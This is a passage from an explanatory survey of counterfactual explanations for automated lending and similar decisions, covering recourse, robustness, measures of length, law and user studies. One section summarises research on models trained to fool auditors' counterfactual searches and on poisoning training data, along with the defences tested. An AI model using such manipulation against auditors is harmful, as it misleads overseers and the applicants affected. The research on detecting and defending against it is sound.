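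Hinns and colleagues used the Adult Income data, with ten DiCE runs per person, to test whether an auditor could catch a provider who avoids mentioning sex, relationship and marital status. When the provider claimed to minimise distance, the auditor could find closer explanations that the provider had withheld. When the provider claimed to change the fewest features, the auditor found no evidence against it in the first ten people's cases, and in only eight of the first 100.

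Average length is an even weaker test. In 25 of 100 paired comparisons, forbidding the sensitive features made explanations shorter on average, because DiCE's random search stops at the first valid change it finds. Hinns and colleagues conclude that standard procedures and reproducible runs are better safeguards than detection afterwards. Ruling out the lender's trick would require making the procedure public before the lender sees any explanations.

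### One action, two features

The explanations so far change some features and leave the rest alone. People can seldom do that. Suppose Cara saves £500 for each year she stays in her job, so each unit of a also raises b by 0.5. Staying t more years then raises her score by

3t + 4 × 0.5t = 5t.

She is 3 points short, so t = 0.6 is enough, while the ordinary counterfactual required a full year. One action changes two features and brings her to (1.6, 1.3). This explanation is longer than "one more year in the job" if we count features, but equally long if we count actions.

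An action can also undo its own benefit, as when Ann gave up her steady job in order to save. Causal recourse, which Amir-Hossein Karimi and colleagues developed, takes such effects into account by searching over actions instead of inputs. The task is to find the action A that

minimises cost(A) subject to f(x_A) ≠ f(x),

where x_A is the input after the action has had all its effects. For Cara, the calculation goes as follows:

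1. Write an equation for how savings arise, here b = 0.5a + u, where u stands for everything else that affects them.
2. Use her present values to find u. Since 1 = 0.5 + u, u is 0.5.
3. Set a to a new value, such as 1.6.
4. Recompute b, which becomes 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3.
5. Run the model on the result, repeat for other actions, and keep the cheapest one that works.

Acting on savings has no effect on time in the job, so a gift to Cara would still have to be £750.

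The backtracking alternative keeps every equation intact and supposes that earlier circumstances were different. If someone had given Cara an extra £300, bringing her savings to £1,300, her score would have been −1.8 and the lender would have refused her. Backtracking instead attributes the higher savings to earlier circumstances. If u was the same, she must have been in her job for 1.6 years, and the lender would have approved her. This describes a more believable applicant, but it would be bad advice to someone with a spare £300. The result also depends on which circumstances we vary. If u was higher instead, she would still have been in her job for one year and the lender would have refused her.

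Both approaches need the equation for savings, and lenders rarely have it. Artelt and colleagues note that causal models are often unknown, so someone has to estimate them from data or get experts to specify them. Beretta adds that most data come from observation rather than experiment, which limits the causal conclusions one can draw.

Advice based on a wrong equation can harm the person who follows it. If each year in the job adds only £250 to Cara's savings, staying 0.6 years raises her score by 2.4 points and she fails, when the plain advice to stay a full year would have worked. But the plain advice also makes a causal assumption, that staying has no effect on her savings. If the job's long commute cost her £500 a year, a full year would add only 1 point.

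### The price of a safety margin

Each of Cara's smallest changes takes her exactly to the decision boundary, so a slight change in the model could make her fail. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning* (Jiang, Leofante and colleagues, 2024) surveys methods that try to prevent this. The table groups the methods by what may change. Some of the methods' guarantees hold only with a certain probability or only for linear models.

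| What may change | What should survive | Methods listed | Methods with a guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model, usually through retraining | validity | 18 | 8 |
| Which of several equally accurate models decides | validity | 3 | 2 |
| The person's new values, which miss the target slightly | validity | 9 | 6 |
| The instance, as between two similar people | the explanation itself | 5 | 2 |

The simplest remedy is to go past the boundary. If Cara has to reach a score of 1 instead of 0, the change in b rises from 0.75 to 1, so she needs another £250. In return, she is safe if retraining moves each weight and the constant by at most 0.25. At her new input, (1, 2), the score can then fall by at most

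0.25 × (1 + 2 + 1) = 1.

If the model stays the same, the margin instead lets her miss her savings target by up to £250. It can't fully cover both risks at once.

This margin makes Cara's change a third larger, but her explanation still names one feature. With yes-or-no features, a margin makes the explanation longer. Dora needed any one of the 13 qualifications she lacked. With a margin of one qualification, she needs two, and the number of equally short explanations rises from 13 to 78.

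More general methods require the counterfactual to be valid for every model in a set of plausible variants. One approach alternates between finding the weight changes that lower the counterfactual's score the most and moving the counterfactual so that it stays valid under them. In deep networks, the scores around a high-scoring point may be much lower, so some methods also require high scores at neighbouring inputs. These methods can give a probability that the counterfactual will stay valid. Mixed-integer programs can guarantee validity for all weight changes up to a limit, but they take more computation.

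Jiang and colleagues report that the trade-offs of robustness are still poorly understood for neural networks. In one comparison, several robust methods often found closer counterfactuals than methods without a margin. Adding a margin can't bring the nearest counterfactual closer, so the methods without one had probably stopped far from the nearest counterfactual. None of the surveyed studies tested how people react when an explanation fails.

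The lender could bear the risk instead. According to Barocas and colleagues, Wachter and colleagues propose that the law should treat a counterfactual as a promise. Cara would then get the loan once she saved the £750, even if the lender had retrained its model, and her explanation could stay as small as possible.

A separate problem is that nearly identical people can get entirely different advice. Suppose a lender approves anyone with three years in the job or £3,000 in savings. By L1 distance, with savings counted in thousands of pounds, an applicant with 1.01 years and £1,000 is closest to approval through the job, while one with 1 year and £1,010 is closest through savings. A safety margin doesn't fix this, but giving each applicant both options does. The survey cites a proof that, under some assumptions, sets of diverse explanations for similar inputs always contain similar members.

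### Models trained to mislead

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021) showed in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* that a model's owner can exploit this instability. They trained networks that look fair when an auditor compares two groups' average distance to a counterfactual. But when the owner makes a small, fixed change to the favoured group's applications before searching, the search finds much closer counterfactuals for that group.

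One of their networks predicted violent crime in US communities. With Wachter's method, the average distance was 35.7 for mostly black communities and 35.3 for the others. After the hidden change, the distance for the others fell about 20-fold, to 1.8. The network's accuracy was 80.9%, compared with 81.2% for an ordinary one, so checking accuracy would not have revealed the change. In seven further tests, with other search methods and a credit dataset, the distance fell by a factor of 1.8 to 4.5.

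The trick works because gradient search can stop at a local minimum. Slack and colleagues measured the distance of 1.8 from the original inputs, so the close counterfactuals already existed and the auditor's search missed them. An exact search would have found them or closer ones, though it may be too slow for a large network.

Slack and colleagues tried three cheaper defences:

- **Starting the search from a randomly altered input.** This cut the advantage from about 20 times to 1.2 times. The manipulated network's accuracy fell to 75.3%, but an honest lender wouldn't necessarily pay that price, since the auditor can change the search without changing the model.
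- **Searching over fewer features.** The manipulation lost its effect as they removed features from the search, with little loss of accuracy. However, leaving features out of the search is also how a provider can avoid mentioning sensitive ones.
- **Using a smaller network.** With a quarter of the parameters, the manipulation was much weaker, but accuracy fell from about 80% to 72%.

An attacker may not need to own the model. *The Effect of Data Poisoning on Counterfactual Explanations* (Artelt, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) showed that corrupting the training data can increase how much one person, a subgroup or everyone must change to get a favourable decision. An exact search doesn't prevent this, because the poisoning moves the closest counterfactual itself further away.

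### Fairness between individuals and groups

Equal average distances don't make explanations fair, since one group might have many options and the other only one. In *Fair Recourse for All*, Ezzeddine, Ammar and colleagues (2026) therefore trained a program to write a list of at most five actions for a whole population. An action is a fixed set of changes to the features, such as a certain rise in income. They compared four requirements. The table gives the shares of women and men who could reverse an unfavourable prediction about Alzheimer's disease, in the order the paper lists its two groups.

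| Requirement | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Each person picks the best action, and both groups succeed about equally often | 87% | 83% |
| One action serves everyone, and both groups succeed about equally often | 76% | 79% |
| Both groups have the same number of widely effective actions | 61.6% | 61.1% |
| The first and third requirements together | 85% | 86% |

Ezzeddine and colleagues conclude that combining individual and group fairness works better than the third requirement alone, but adding a requirement can't improve the best achievable result. The program probably did worse under the third requirement because its training for that requirement rewarded the number of effective actions rather than the share of people who succeeded. On income data, with groups defined by race, success rates were at least 97% under every requirement.

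The test also measures less than the word "individual" suggests. Individual fairness usually means that similar people get similar explanations, but the first requirement compares success rates between groups. Two similar people can still pick different actions from the list. The Alzheimer's actions are also doubtful as recourse, because they change scores on tests of memory and daily functioning, which a patient can't simply decide to raise.

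A shared list is compact for a population but less precise for each person. When one action was used for everyone in the income data, the average Gower distance was 0.19. Dividing people into three clusters of similar cases, each with its own action, reduced it to between 0.10 and 0.17. In the Alzheimer's data, clustering raised the number of distinct actions from three to eight. Each patient still chooses from only two or three, but anyone checking the whole scheme for fairness has to read all eight.

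## Measuring the length and simplicity of an explanation

Fay's 1,140 shortest explanations are equally short because we measured length by counting features. If we counted words, an explanation that names a degree, a pension and a car would be shorter than one whose three features include "no missed payments in the last 24 months". The shortest explanation depends on what we count, and researchers count many different things.

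### What the common measures leave out

*Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 362 publications that proposed automatic ways to score explanations, and sorted the scores into 41 groups. Five of the groups measure how concise an explanation is. The largest of these draws on 51 publications and measures size, which can mean bytes, rules, features or words depending on the form of the explanation. The table lists the main measures. The last row is not from the review but matters for any explanation that introduces its own terms.

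| Measure | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Features changed | features that differ from the instance | the size of each change, the new values and any conditions |
| Rules and terms | rules in a set, or conditions in a rule | how hard each condition is to understand |
| Share of pixels | pixels shown or altered | where they are and what they show |
| Enclosing box | area of the smallest rectangle around the marked pixels | how much of the rectangle is empty |
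| Compressed file size | bytes after compression | whether the pattern means anything to a person |
| Words | words or sentences | whether the reader knows them |
| New concepts | terms the reader has to learn first | how long each definition is |

The area an explanation covers and the area of the smallest rectangle around it can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Two patches of 10 by 10 pixels in opposite corners of a 224-by-224 photograph cover 0.4% of it, but the smallest rectangle around both is the whole photograph. A single patch of 50 by 50 pixels covers 5% by either measure.

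The same happens with methods that give every feature an importance score. One can count the features with a score above zero, or compute the entropy of the scores, which is low when a few features have most of the importance. Suppose one method gives four features 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% of the importance, and another gives them 50%, 50%, 0% and 0%. The first explanation has more features (four against two) but lower entropy (0.24 bits against 1 bit).

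The number of rules needed to describe a policy depends on what a rule may contain. Dora's lender approves anyone with at least 13 of 25 qualifications. If rules can only join qualifications with "and", describing this policy takes 5,200,300 rules of 13 terms each, one for every way to choose 13 qualifications from 25. A single rule is enough if rules can also state a minimum number of qualifications.

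Dembinsky and colleagues point out that few of the measures have a threshold for a good score. They also warn that many counterfactual methods optimise the same quantities that researchers later use to judge them. DiCE, for example, ends by undoing unnecessary changes, so a low number of changed features mainly shows that this step worked. A method that names the same concept for every input would score very well on conciseness even though its explanations would be worthless, which is why the review puts faithfulness first.

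### Length in bits

Description length measures features, values and conditions on one scale. It is the number of bits needed to pick out an explanation from all those the reader thought possible, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Picking out one of N equally likely explanations takes log₂ N bits.

Suppose a model has 60 features and the explanation names two of them. There are

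(60 × 59) / 2 = 1,770

possible pairs, and log₂ 1,770 is about 10.8 bits. There are about 4.2 × 10¹⁵ ways to choose 20 features from 60, so naming 20 takes about 51.9 bits. Ten times as many features need only about five times as many bits. Naming 58 of the 60 takes 10.8 bits again, because "all except these two" identifies the set just as well. (A reader who doesn't know how many features to expect needs up to 5.9 bits more for the number itself.)

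These figures cover only the names of the features. The full length of a counterfactual explanation is

bits for the changed features + bits for their new values + bits for the support,

where the support is the list of features that must stay as they are. A changed yes-or-no feature needs no bits for its new value, since there is only one other value it can take. An income stated to the nearest pound, anywhere from £0 to £65,535, needs 16 bits. The support needs no values, because the reader already has them.

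| Explanation, with 60 features | Changed features | New values | Support | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change income to an exact figure | 5.9 | 16.0 | none stated | 21.9 |
| Change three yes-or-no features | 15.1 | 0 | none stated | 15.1 |
| Change two yes-or-no features and keep 20 others | 10.8 | 0 | 50.7 | 61.5 |
| Change five yes-or-no features and keep three others | 22.4 | 0 | 14.7 | 37.1 |

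The income explanation changes the fewest features, but once we count the values, it is longer than the one with three yes-or-no features. Once we count the support, the explanation that changes two features is longer than the one that changes five, because 20 other features have to stay the same. That number is realistic, since supports averaged 20.6 features in the neural-network experiments described earlier.

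Rounding can reverse the first result again. If the lender states the income to the nearest £1,000, the value needs only about 6 bits and the total falls to 11.9 bits. The explanation stays valid as long as the lender rounds up and more income never hurts the application, although the stated income is then slightly higher than necessary.

The calculation also assumes that the reader finds every set of features equally likely. A message with probability p takes −log₂ p bits. If applicants expect half of all refusals to depend on income and one in a thousand to depend on race, naming income takes one bit and naming race takes about ten. The surprising explanation is therefore longer, although applicants most need to hear it. Description length measures how much an explanation tells the reader, so minimising it without regard to content would favour telling people what they already believe.

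### When a new concept saves space

Broader terms can shorten an explanation. In *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms*, Ramon, Vermeire and colleagues (2021) give the example of an advertising model whose explanation can name a category of websites, such as "Data Science", instead of the sites a person visited. They measure an explanation's complexity by its number of features, which they call a convenient proxy.

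A category needs a definition only if the reader doesn't already know it. Suppose a lender invents the category "financial footing" for 20 of its 60 features. Defining it takes 51.9 bits. Each use of the name then takes log₂ 61, or 5.9 bits, because there are now 61 names to choose from.

| Number of explanations that use the group | Listing the features each time | Defining the concept once |
|---|---|---|
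| 1 | 51.9 bits | 57.8 bits |
| 2 | 103.8 bits | 63.8 bits |
| 10 | 519 bits | 111 bits |

The concept saves space from the second use onwards. That helps an auditor who reads hundreds of decisions, but an applicant who gets one letter would be better off with the list. A letter that uses the name without defining it is even shorter, but only because the applicant has to guess what the name covers.

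No vocabulary-free measure exists to settle such cases. The best-known candidate is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given text. Changing the programming language alters this length by at most a fixed constant, which is negligible for a long text but can be larger than a 15-bit explanation. No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every text.

### Counting causes and counting roots

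In *Simplicity and Probability in Causal Explanation*, the psychologist Tania Lombrozo (2007) defined an explanation's simplicity as the number of causes it invokes. Her participants read about an alien with two symptoms, which could come from one disease that causes both or from two other diseases that each cause one. Other things being equal, people preferred the single disease.

In further experiments, the two diseases together were more probable than the single one, but people still needed disproportionate evidence before they favoured the pair. Those who chose the single disease when it was unlikely also tended to overestimate how common it was. People stopped preferring the single disease when the information about probabilities clearly supported the more complex explanation.

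Pacer and Lombrozo (2017) refined the measure in *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root*. They compared counting every cause with counting only root causes, which the explanation leaves unexplained. For example, suppose that a woman's credit score has fallen and there are three possible explanations.

| Explanation | Causes | Root causes |
|---|---|---|
| She missed payments | 1 | 1 |
| Her employer closed, so she lost her job, so she missed payments | 3 | 1 |
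| She missed payments and ran up a large card balance | 2 | 2 |

If we count all causes, the chain that starts with her employer is the most complex of the three explanations. If we count only roots, it ties with the first and is simpler than the last, because everything in it follows from one event. In four experiments, Pacer and Lombrozo found that people preferred explanations with fewer roots. They suggest that such explanations efficiently convey information that helps with later predictions and interventions. For example, someone who knows that the employer closed can also predict that the woman's former colleagues will have trouble with their loans.

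When a model's features are independent, the number of changed features always equals the number of roots, because no feature's value is explained by another's. The two counts can differ when features affect each other. For example, if Cara stays in her job longer, her savings also grow. That explanation changes two features but has one root, her time in the job, so counting roots gives the same answer as counting actions.

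### Whether simpler explanations are likelier to be true

Lombrozo's participants seemed to treat simplicity as evidence of truth, and research that Ramon and colleagues cite also found that people judge simple explanations to be better and more likely to be true. This is sometimes reasonable when we compare rival causes. Suppose each of the alien diseases affects one alien in 50, independently of the others, and always causes its symptoms. The probability of the single disease is 1/50 and that of the pair is 1/50 × 1/50 = 1/2,500, so the single disease is 50 times as likely. But if the single disease affects only one alien in 10,000, the pair is four times as likely. Fewer causes usually means fewer probabilities to multiply, but once we know the probabilities, we learn nothing more from the number of causes.

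This argument does not carry over to explanations of a model's decision. All of Fay's 1,140 explanations are true, and running the model confirms each one. When nobody has checked, a shorter explanation is the riskier claim. If Ben's guarantor alone fixes his approval, so does any larger set that includes the guarantor, but the reverse doesn't hold. Someone who doesn't know the lender's rule should therefore be more confident about the larger set. The same is true of contrastive sets, because if a change to savings alone can alter the output, so can some change within savings and job together.

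A better argument for simplicity comes from statistics. Suppose a researcher looks for a rule of the form "the model approves exactly those applicants who have all of these features", and accepts any rule that matches the model on 100 random applications. A rule that is wrong about 10% of applications passes this test with a probability of

0.9¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.000027.

There are 1,770 rules with two features, so even if all of them were wrong this often, we would expect only about 0.05 of them to pass. About 110 billion of the 4.2 × 10¹⁵ rules with 20 features could pass by luck. A two-feature rule that passes therefore deserves more trust than a 20-feature rule that does.

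However, the researcher is protected by having few candidate rules, not by having few features in each rule. If she had written down 1,770 rules of 20 features each before looking at any data, one that fit the data would deserve as much trust as a two-feature rule that did. A researcher who tries thousands of definitions of "financial footing" before finding a one-concept rule that fits has a short explanation but little evidence for it.

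Another reason to prefer short explanations is that they are easier to use. Ramon and colleagues cite the classic estimate that people can hold about seven pieces of information in short-term memory. This limit is a reason to choose the shortest of several explanations that someone has already checked, but not to believe an unchecked explanation because it is the shortest.

### Trading simplicity against accuracy and relevance

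David Watson and Luciano Floridi (2021) treat simplicity as one of three aims in *The Explanation Game*. They imagine a question-and-answer game in which players look for the best explanations of a prediction, judged by accuracy, simplicity and relevance to the person asking. The game produces a Pareto front over these aims.

The loan neuron has eight possible inputs, so we can work this out for Ann. She has a steady job and could save, but knows nobody who would guarantee the loan.

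| Rule offered to Ann for who gets a loan | Features | Inputs where it matches the neuron | Can she use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone with a guarantor | 1 | 7 of 8 | no |
| Anyone with savings | 1 | 5 of 8 | yes |
| Anyone with a steady job | 1 | 5 of 8 | no |
| Anyone with a steady job and savings, or with a guarantor | 3 | 8 of 8 | yes |

Only the third of the four rules drops off the front, because the savings rule is just as simple and accurate and is also useful to her. If relevance were not a criterion, the savings rule would drop off too, since the guarantor rule is equally short and more accurate.

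The framework doesn't select one of the remaining explanations, and it shouldn't, since an auditor would want the full rule while Ann might be content with the savings rule. But it still needs a measure of simplicity first. If we counted actions instead of features, for example, the savings rule would drop out, because Ann already has the job and so the full rule would require no more actions from her.

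### What the law asks for

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a case in which a mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract on the basis of an automated credit assessment. The company that made the assessment told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. This did not explain the refusal, and the score it showed her suggested that her credit was very good.

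The Court held that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles her to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be concise and intelligible enough. The Court did not say how long a concise explanation may be.

According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), it "could" be appropriate to tell the person how far different data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, but the court only suggests it. But the person must be able to understand which of their data the company used, and how. If the second lender told Cara only that another £750 in savings would have got her the loan, that would probably not be enough, because it leaves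 out that the lender also counts her years in the job.

A concise explanation is also hard to check. An expert appointed by the Viennese court wanted the company to disclose its formula and a year's worth of other scores so that the woman could verify what it told her. If a company claims that such information is a trade secret or contains other people's data, it must give the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the person may see.

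US rules come closer to setting a number. Regulation B governs how lenders explain refusals. *Comment for 1002.9*, part of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on the regulation, doesn't require a specific number of reasons but advises that giving more than four is "not likely to be helpful to the applicant". Lenders also may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. These two instructions conflict in a case like Fay's, where 20 missing qualifications carry equal weight. A firmer limit of four factors, or sometimes five, applies to a separate disclosure about credit scores, which doesn't replace the statement of reasons.

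Lenders also don't have to state how a factor counted against the applicant. For example, the CFPB accepts "length of residence" in place of "too short a period of residence". Naming four of 60 factors takes 18.9 bits, and stating whether each value was too high or too low takes only four more. Leaving out those four bits makes the explanation much less useful, because the applicant doesn't learn which way to change each factor.

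Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of a system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements, but it doesn't specify how many reasons an explanation should give. It covers decisions that significantly affect someone and rest on the output of certain high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. It applies only where EU law doesn't already provide such a right, so it could help most when a person makes the final decision, since the GDPR right applies to decisions based solely on automated processing.

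The date from which people can rely on Article 86 has become less clear. The Act's general date of application was 2 August 2026, but The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amending law has postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The duties for the first group of systems, which includes credit scoring, are now due to apply on 2 December 2027. Article 86 is separate from those duties, so the right may formally apply already. But it applies only to systems classed as high-risk, and it may have little practical effect until the postponed rules apply.

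## What experiments with people show about short explanations

Experiments with readers can test the official US advice that more than four reasons are unlikely to help an applicant. But an explanation can help in several ways. Suppose the second lender tells Cara that she would have got the loan with £1,750 in savings instead of £1,000. She may like this explanation. She may use it to check whether the refusal fits the lender's stated rules, or to predict the lender's other decisions. She may also make a better decision about, for example, whether to save or wait.

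Success at one of these doesn't guarantee success at the others. Cara's brother has £2,000 in savings but has only just started his job. Going by her letter, Cara expects him to get a loan, but his score is 4 × 2 − 10 = −2 and the lender refuses him. She could be satisfied with the letter's explanation even though it led her to the wrong prediction.

Domnich (2025), in the doctoral thesis *Advancing Human-Centric Counterfactual Explanations in Explainable AI*, complains that user studies often ask only for an overall rating of satisfaction or trust. Many methods are not tested with users at all. Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025), in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, cite a 2021 review by Mark Keane and colleagues, which found that 21% of studies of counterfactual methods included any user test and 7% included one that compared different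 methods. Domnich cites the same group as finding that 7% included any user test, but this is probably the figure for comparisons.

### Checking a decision against a list of rules

The most careful experiments on length don't use counterfactual explanations. Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, gave people short lists of if-then rules and asked whether a recommendation was consistent with them. The rules described the food preferences or medical treatment of imaginary aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. The researchers wrote the rules by hand, which let them change one property at a time:

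- **Length.** The list had 2, 6 or 10 lines, and each line's recommendation had 2 or 5 terms.
- **New concepts.** The list used between one and five invented concepts. For example, an alien that was coughing or checking the news counted as "windy". The list either defined the concept on its own line and then used the name, or wrote out the full condition wherever it applied.
- **Repeated terms.** Each condition appeared between one and five times.

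The first study recruited 600 people online, 100 for each combination of property and subject, and kept the 452 who passed the practice questions. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019), by largely the same team, reports a larger version with 900 recruits and two more tasks. In one, people predicted the recommendation themselves. In the other, they judged whether changing one fact about the alien would change whether the recommendation was right. Only 367 of the 900 passed the practice questions, so the results describe people who could already do the task reasonably well.

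The table gives the estimated extra time per question, in seconds. Both teams timed only correct answers.

| Change to the explanation | Narayanan and colleagues: recipes | Narayanan and colleagues: medicine | Lage and colleagues: recipes | Lage and colleagues: medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One more line | 3.8 | 3.3 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| One more term in each recommendation | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
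| One more new concept | 8.4 | 4.6 | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| Naming the concepts instead of writing them out | 15.3 | 11.8 | 7.9 | 13.0 |
| One more repetition of each condition | 2.4 | 2.1 | 0.9 | 1.9 |

New concepts slowed people down the most in both studies. In the later one, an extra concept added about as much time as five or six extra lines. Repetition added little time, and its effect was statistically significant only for recipes in the first study. According to the later study's text, the effects of lines and terms were significant only for recipes, but the p-values in its table indicate significant effects for medicine instead.

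Each extra line also added about two-thirds less time in the second study. The two extra tasks and small differences in how the researchers built the lists may explain some of this. An estimate of seconds per line therefore cannot be assumed to hold for a loan letter, although the larger slowdown from new concepts appeared in all four sets of results.

### Longer lists and wrong answers

Slower reading matters less if people still get the right answer. Narayanan and colleagues, who had told participants to put accuracy before speed, conclude that the changes had little effect on accuracy. However, two effects on medicine questions were significant: people made more mistakes as the list got longer and fewer as it used more new concepts.

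The size of these effects depends on how one reads the coefficients. The paper describes a logistic regression, but the p-values imply margins of error too small for a logistic regression on that many answers. The coefficients are probably changes in the share of correct answers. If so, each extra line lowered that share by 1.7 percentage points on medicine questions, or about 14 points between a list of 2 lines and one of 10. That would be a large effect for anyone who relies on people to check a model's decisions.

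Lage and colleagues did not replicate this effect. None of their changes to the explanation significantly affected accuracy, and the estimates for length were close to zero. Together, the two studies provide good evidence that longer lists slow people down and weak evidence that they cause mistakes. The fall in mistakes with more concepts is also uncertain. If it is real, people may be concentrating harder on lists they find difficult, as Narayanan and colleagues suggest.

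The type of question made a bigger difference than the length of the list. Questions about a changed fact took 9 to 21 seconds longer than prediction questions, while eight extra lines added only 8 or 9 seconds in the same study. People also got the changed-fact questions wrong more often, and in the length experiments their odds of answering correctly were about a fifth to a quarter of those for prediction questions.

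This is an argument for counterfactual explanations, though neither team tested them. Working out from a set of rules what would have happened is slow and error-prone, and a counterfactual explanation gives the answer directly for one change. An applicant who wants to know about a different change still has to work out the result herself.

### Why a named concept was slower

In the previous section's calculation, defining "financial footing" saved bits as soon as a second explanation used the term. In the experiment by Lage and colleagues, each named concept appeared twice after its definition, yet people took 8 to 13 seconds longer with these lists than with lists that repeated the full condition. People in the first study also tended to like the lists with named concepts less, although that difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

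One likely reason is that readers have to look up a name on another line. To apply a rule about windy weekends, a person has to find the definition of "windy", check whether the alien meets it, and return to the rule. When the rule is written with "coughing or checking the news", the conditions are all in one place. Lage and colleagues suggest that highlighting the relevant terms might remove the difference.

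The result may also depend on how odd the concepts were. People were unlikely to guess that a coughing alien is "windy", and each question described a new alien with new rules, so learning a definition didn't help with later questions. Both teams cite 2016 work by Ute Schmid and colleagues, in which intermediate concepts that people recognised sometimes helped them work out a program's result faster. A loan officer who uses the term "debt-to-income ratio" every day does not have to look it up, so the named concept is probably quicker for her than the formula, though it may not be for Cara.

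### Predicting what the model will do

Someone who can see all of a model's rules can predict its output by following them, which takes less work when there are fewer rules. Lage and colleagues mention an experiment on house prices by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, in which people had more trouble predicting the output accurately when the explanation was longer. People also predicted less accurately when they couldn't see how the model worked, even after many examples.

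Todd Kulesza and colleagues seem to have found the opposite in a 2013 study of a recommendation system. They varied how completely the explanations described the system and whether they contained anything false. According to Lage and colleagues, more complete explanations were important for people to form an accurate picture of how the system worked. The study was qualitative, so there is no figure for how much they helped.

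The two results are compatible. A short explanation can describe all of a model that uses only two features, but it has to leave something out if the model uses sixty, and the reader will guess the rest. Cara was wrong about her brother because her letter left out the second feature. A small model is easier for people to predict, but a short account of a large model doesn't give them that advantage, even though the two may look the same on the page.

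Counterfactual explanations can improve people's predictions even though they leave out a great deal. Greta Warren, Ruth Byrne and Mark Keane published two experiments in 2023 with more than 330 people. Choudhury and colleagues report that people who read counterfactual explanations predicted more accurately than those who read causal explanations or none. People also found changes to categories alone easier to understand than changes to both categories and numbers. A change from "renting" to "owning" is a single step, but a reader told that an income of £45,000 would have been enough still has to guess what happens at £40,000.

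Explanations that help people predict better don't necessarily satisfy them more. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which people's performance and their opinion of the explanations diverged. It also cites a 2022 paper by Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, which found that people in an abstract task learned better from the closest counterfactuals than from plausible ones.

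This finding makes sense if the aim is to learn where the decision boundary lies, since a plausible counterfactual may be well beyond it. The largest house in the data, which o3 often proposed, is an example. The finding doesn't show that implausible changes are good advice, because people have nothing to act on in an abstract task.

### When people like a longer explanation

Ramon and colleagues tested whether people prefer explanations with three features or six. In each question, people read about a fictional consumer and chose which of two explanations they would prefer in that person's place. The two explanations always differed in type (a counterfactual or a ranking of features by importance), length (three features or six) and level of detail (specific items or broad categories). The researchers varied the combinations so that they could separate the effects with a statistical model.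 The first study had 216 respondents and covered advertisements and refused loans. The second had 960 and covered small loans and mortgages, both granted and refused.

One can use the published coefficients to calculate the probability that a respondent with average preferences would choose an explanation with six features over one with three if the two were otherwise alike.

| Decision explained | Chance of choosing six features over three |
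|---|---|
| Targeted advertisement | 66% |
| Loan refused, first study | 72% |
| Small loan refused | 52% |
| Mortgage refused | 64% |
| Small loan granted | 68% |
| Mortgage granted | 67% |

Every result except the one for small refused loans differs statistically significantly from an even split. These results are evidence against the assumption that people want the fewest features possible. They don't show that people want as many as possible, because nobody saw an explanation with seven or more.

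The result is also weaker evidence about counterfactual explanations than it seems, because the statistical model estimated one effect of length for both importance rankings and counterfactuals. People may have wanted longer rankings but not longer counterfactuals. Three more features in a ranking add information, but in a counterfactual they are three more things that would have had to be different, which can mean much more work for an applicant.

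When loans were granted, format mattered more than length. The same calculation gives a chance of about 85% that an average respondent would choose a ranking of factors for and against the decision over a counterfactual. People who get a loan seem to have little use for an explanation of how they could have been refused. For refusals, the formats did not differ significantly.

Respondents also preferred specific features to broad categories for every kind of loan decision, but preferred categories for advertisements. So broad categories, which shorten explanations of advertisements by grouping websites, probably wouldn't be popular in loan letters. The preference for specific features in loan decisions was stronger among people who did well on a test of resisting an obvious but wrong answer. Those people didn't clearly differ from other respondents in how many features they wanted.

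### Feasibility matters more than length

Domnich's thesis looks at what satisfaction with an explanation depends on. She and her colleagues wrote or generated 30 counterfactual scenarios about income and diabetes, and deliberately made some incomplete, unrealistic or long. After excluding careless answers, they had 196 people's ratings of every scenario on eight qualities, including overall satisfaction and complexity, which ran from "too simple" to "too complex".

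A model predicting satisfaction from the other seven ratings explained about 76% of the variation. Predicted satisfaction rose by 0.36 points on a six-point scale for each extra point of either feasibility or trust that the changes would work. The increase was 0.17 for completeness and 0.08 for complexity. Moving from the simplest to the most complex end of the scale would therefore raise predicted satisfaction by at most 0.4 points, compared with about 1.8 for moving from the least to the most feasible.

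The coefficient for complexity is small and positive, so people were slightly more satisfied with explanations they rated towards the complex end of the scale. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025), the article version of this analysis, suggests that people in some fields like more detail as long as the changes are feasible and believable.

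These numbers don't show what causes satisfaction. The same people gave all the ratings, and someone who likes an explanation may rate it higher on everything. Ratings of nearly all the qualities rose and fell together. The definitions also overlap. Participants rated satisfaction by how well the scenario explained how to reach a different outcome, and trust by whether the changes would bring that outcome about, so a strong link between the two is unsurprising. The weak link between satisfaction and complexity is more informative, because the researchers deliberately varied the number of changed features.

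### Do the usual measures match the ratings?

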